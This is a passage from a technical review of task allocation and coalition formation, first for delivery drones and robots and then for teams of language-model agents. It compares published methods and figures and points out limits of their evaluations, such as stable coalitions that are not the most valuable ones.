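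One way around this is to leave most of the procedure to a hand-designed algorithm. *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation* (2026) uses a learned policy to suggest tasks to delivery drones within a coalition formation algorithm that always ends in a stable state, where no drone would gain by changing only its own choice. In the 32/80 scenario, the average cost was 39.76% lower than with HOCF, one of the baselines, and the method also worked in indoor flights. However, a stable result is not necessarily optimal, and the improvement over HOCF is hard to interpret without knowing how far HOCF was from the best solution.

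Hand-designed methods are improving too. *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (Martin, 2026) presents a method that repeatedly divides robots and tasks into small clusters and improves the assignment within each. Every robot stays in the same cluster as its current task, so the overall assignment never gets worse from one round to the next. In simulation, the method found better solutions than simulated annealing, a group auction, and a method based on the robots' individual preferences, and it was faster than the first two. A new learned policy would have to beat methods like this one, not only the greedy rule or an older auction.

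### Teams of language models

Developers increasingly run several language models as a team, with each handling part of a job. Nobody has a formula for the value of such a team, so the only way to find it is to run the team, which costs money and gives a different result each time. An exact solver therefore has no table of team values to start from. This makes learned methods more attractive than in the robot problems, but also harder to check. The clearest comparisons use simplified tasks with a known optimum.

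Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested two to six simulated robots on a grid with as many goals as robots. Each robot had its own copy of a language model that had not been trained for the task. The models ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. If several robots wanted the same goal, each model separately named the robot that should get it, and the conflict was resolved if they all named the same one. With the best of the seven models, it took 13.74 steps on average for every robot to reach a goal, compared with 13.17 for the optimal assignment and 16.11 for a greedy rule. Robots using that model agreed at the first attempt in 96.6% of conflicts. Two of the models did worse than the greedy rule.

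Each of these robots also has enough information to solve the problem itself, since it receives the full table of distances and six robots can be matched to six goals in only 720 ways. In a conflict, the instructions include the payoff of each agreement, so robots running a short program that picks the highest payoff and breaks ties by number would agree every time. No coalitions form, because every goal takes exactly one robot. The study is good evidence that copies of one model can make compatible choices without negotiating, but it doesn't test whether they can find valuable groups.

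Older models had more trouble with such assignments. In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers with the Hungarian algorithm's and found that larger models gave the optimal assignment more often. They then tested three ways of running a simulated kitchen. The figures below are for six workers.

| Who decides | Orders completed | Cost |
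|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 controls every worker | 98 | $27.10 |
| Claude 3.7 makes a plan, Llama 70B workers choose their actions | 77 | $15.90 |
| Llama 70B workers choose without a plan | 40 | $26.00 |

Workers completed the most orders under central control and the most orders per dollar under a shared plan. They did worst on both measures when they decided entirely for themselves. Planners also assigned work more efficiently when they were given each worker's past success rate than when they had to infer it as the work went on. These models are now well out of date, so the ranking of the three arrangements is more informative than the numbers.

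In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prompted language models to compare possible groups in five steps and state which they preferred to join. An outcome was stable if no agent preferred to switch groups. In 2,400 episodes, 73.2% of outcomes were stable with this prompt, compared with 41.8% with an ordinary one.

A stable set of coalitions doesn't necessarily have a high total value. Under Guo and colleagues' value function, the total is always highest when every agent works alone. The function averages the group's best score on each skill, then subtracts a coordination cost of 0.15·k^1.3 for k members. Merging two groups can't raise this average above the sum of their separate averages, and it always increases the total coordination cost, which is 0.30 for two single agents and about 0.37 for a pair. In their example, two agents are worth 0.21 as a pair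 but about 0.31 and 0.30 alone. The 73.2% therefore can't show that language models find the most valuable coalitions.

The formula also assumes that a group does as well on each skill as its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that real teams do worse. On five benchmarks, it compared teams with the score they would get by always relying on whichever member was right. The shortfall was 6.3% on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 41.1% on the text questions of the much harder HLE. This comparison overstates what teams could achieve, since no team can know in advance who is right. But teams that were told who the expert was still reached only 36% on HLE, up from 28%. A planner who predicts a team's value from its members' separate scores will therefore tend to overestimate it.

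In *The Geometry of Dialogue*, Furuya and Kitagawa (2025) score pairs of models instead of individual models. They have the models talk two at a time, measure how coherent each conversation is, and group the models that talk coherently with each other. These teams beat random teams and did about as well as teams chosen by people who knew the models' specialities. The method is close to using pair weights as a value function and has the same weakness, which is that the data don't show effects among three or more members.

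Several recent systems train one model to assemble the team, which moves the decision back to a central program. In *COLLATOR* (2026), a model writes a plan that assigns each part of a job to a small, medium or large worker model. For each training task, it produces four candidate plans, runs the valid ones, and learns by comparing their rewards. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) likewise trains only the coordinating model, and its reward depends on performance, cost and whether the plans can be carried out.

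These systems also face the credit assignment problem. A job may fail because of the choice of workers, one worker's mistake, or a single misleading message. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, found few methods that estimate how the result would have changed without a particular message. None of the methods it collected explicitly trained the decision of when to stop.

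When there are only a few candidate agents, researchers could measure how good the learned choices are by testing every possible team. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives an example with five candidates: a planner, a searcher, a coder, a critic and a security auditor. In its example, a research task needs search and checking, while deploying software needs code and a security review. Five candidates can form only 31 teams, so running each team several times on a few hundred tasks would be expensive but feasible. The results would show how far a trained coordinator's choices fall short of the best available team.
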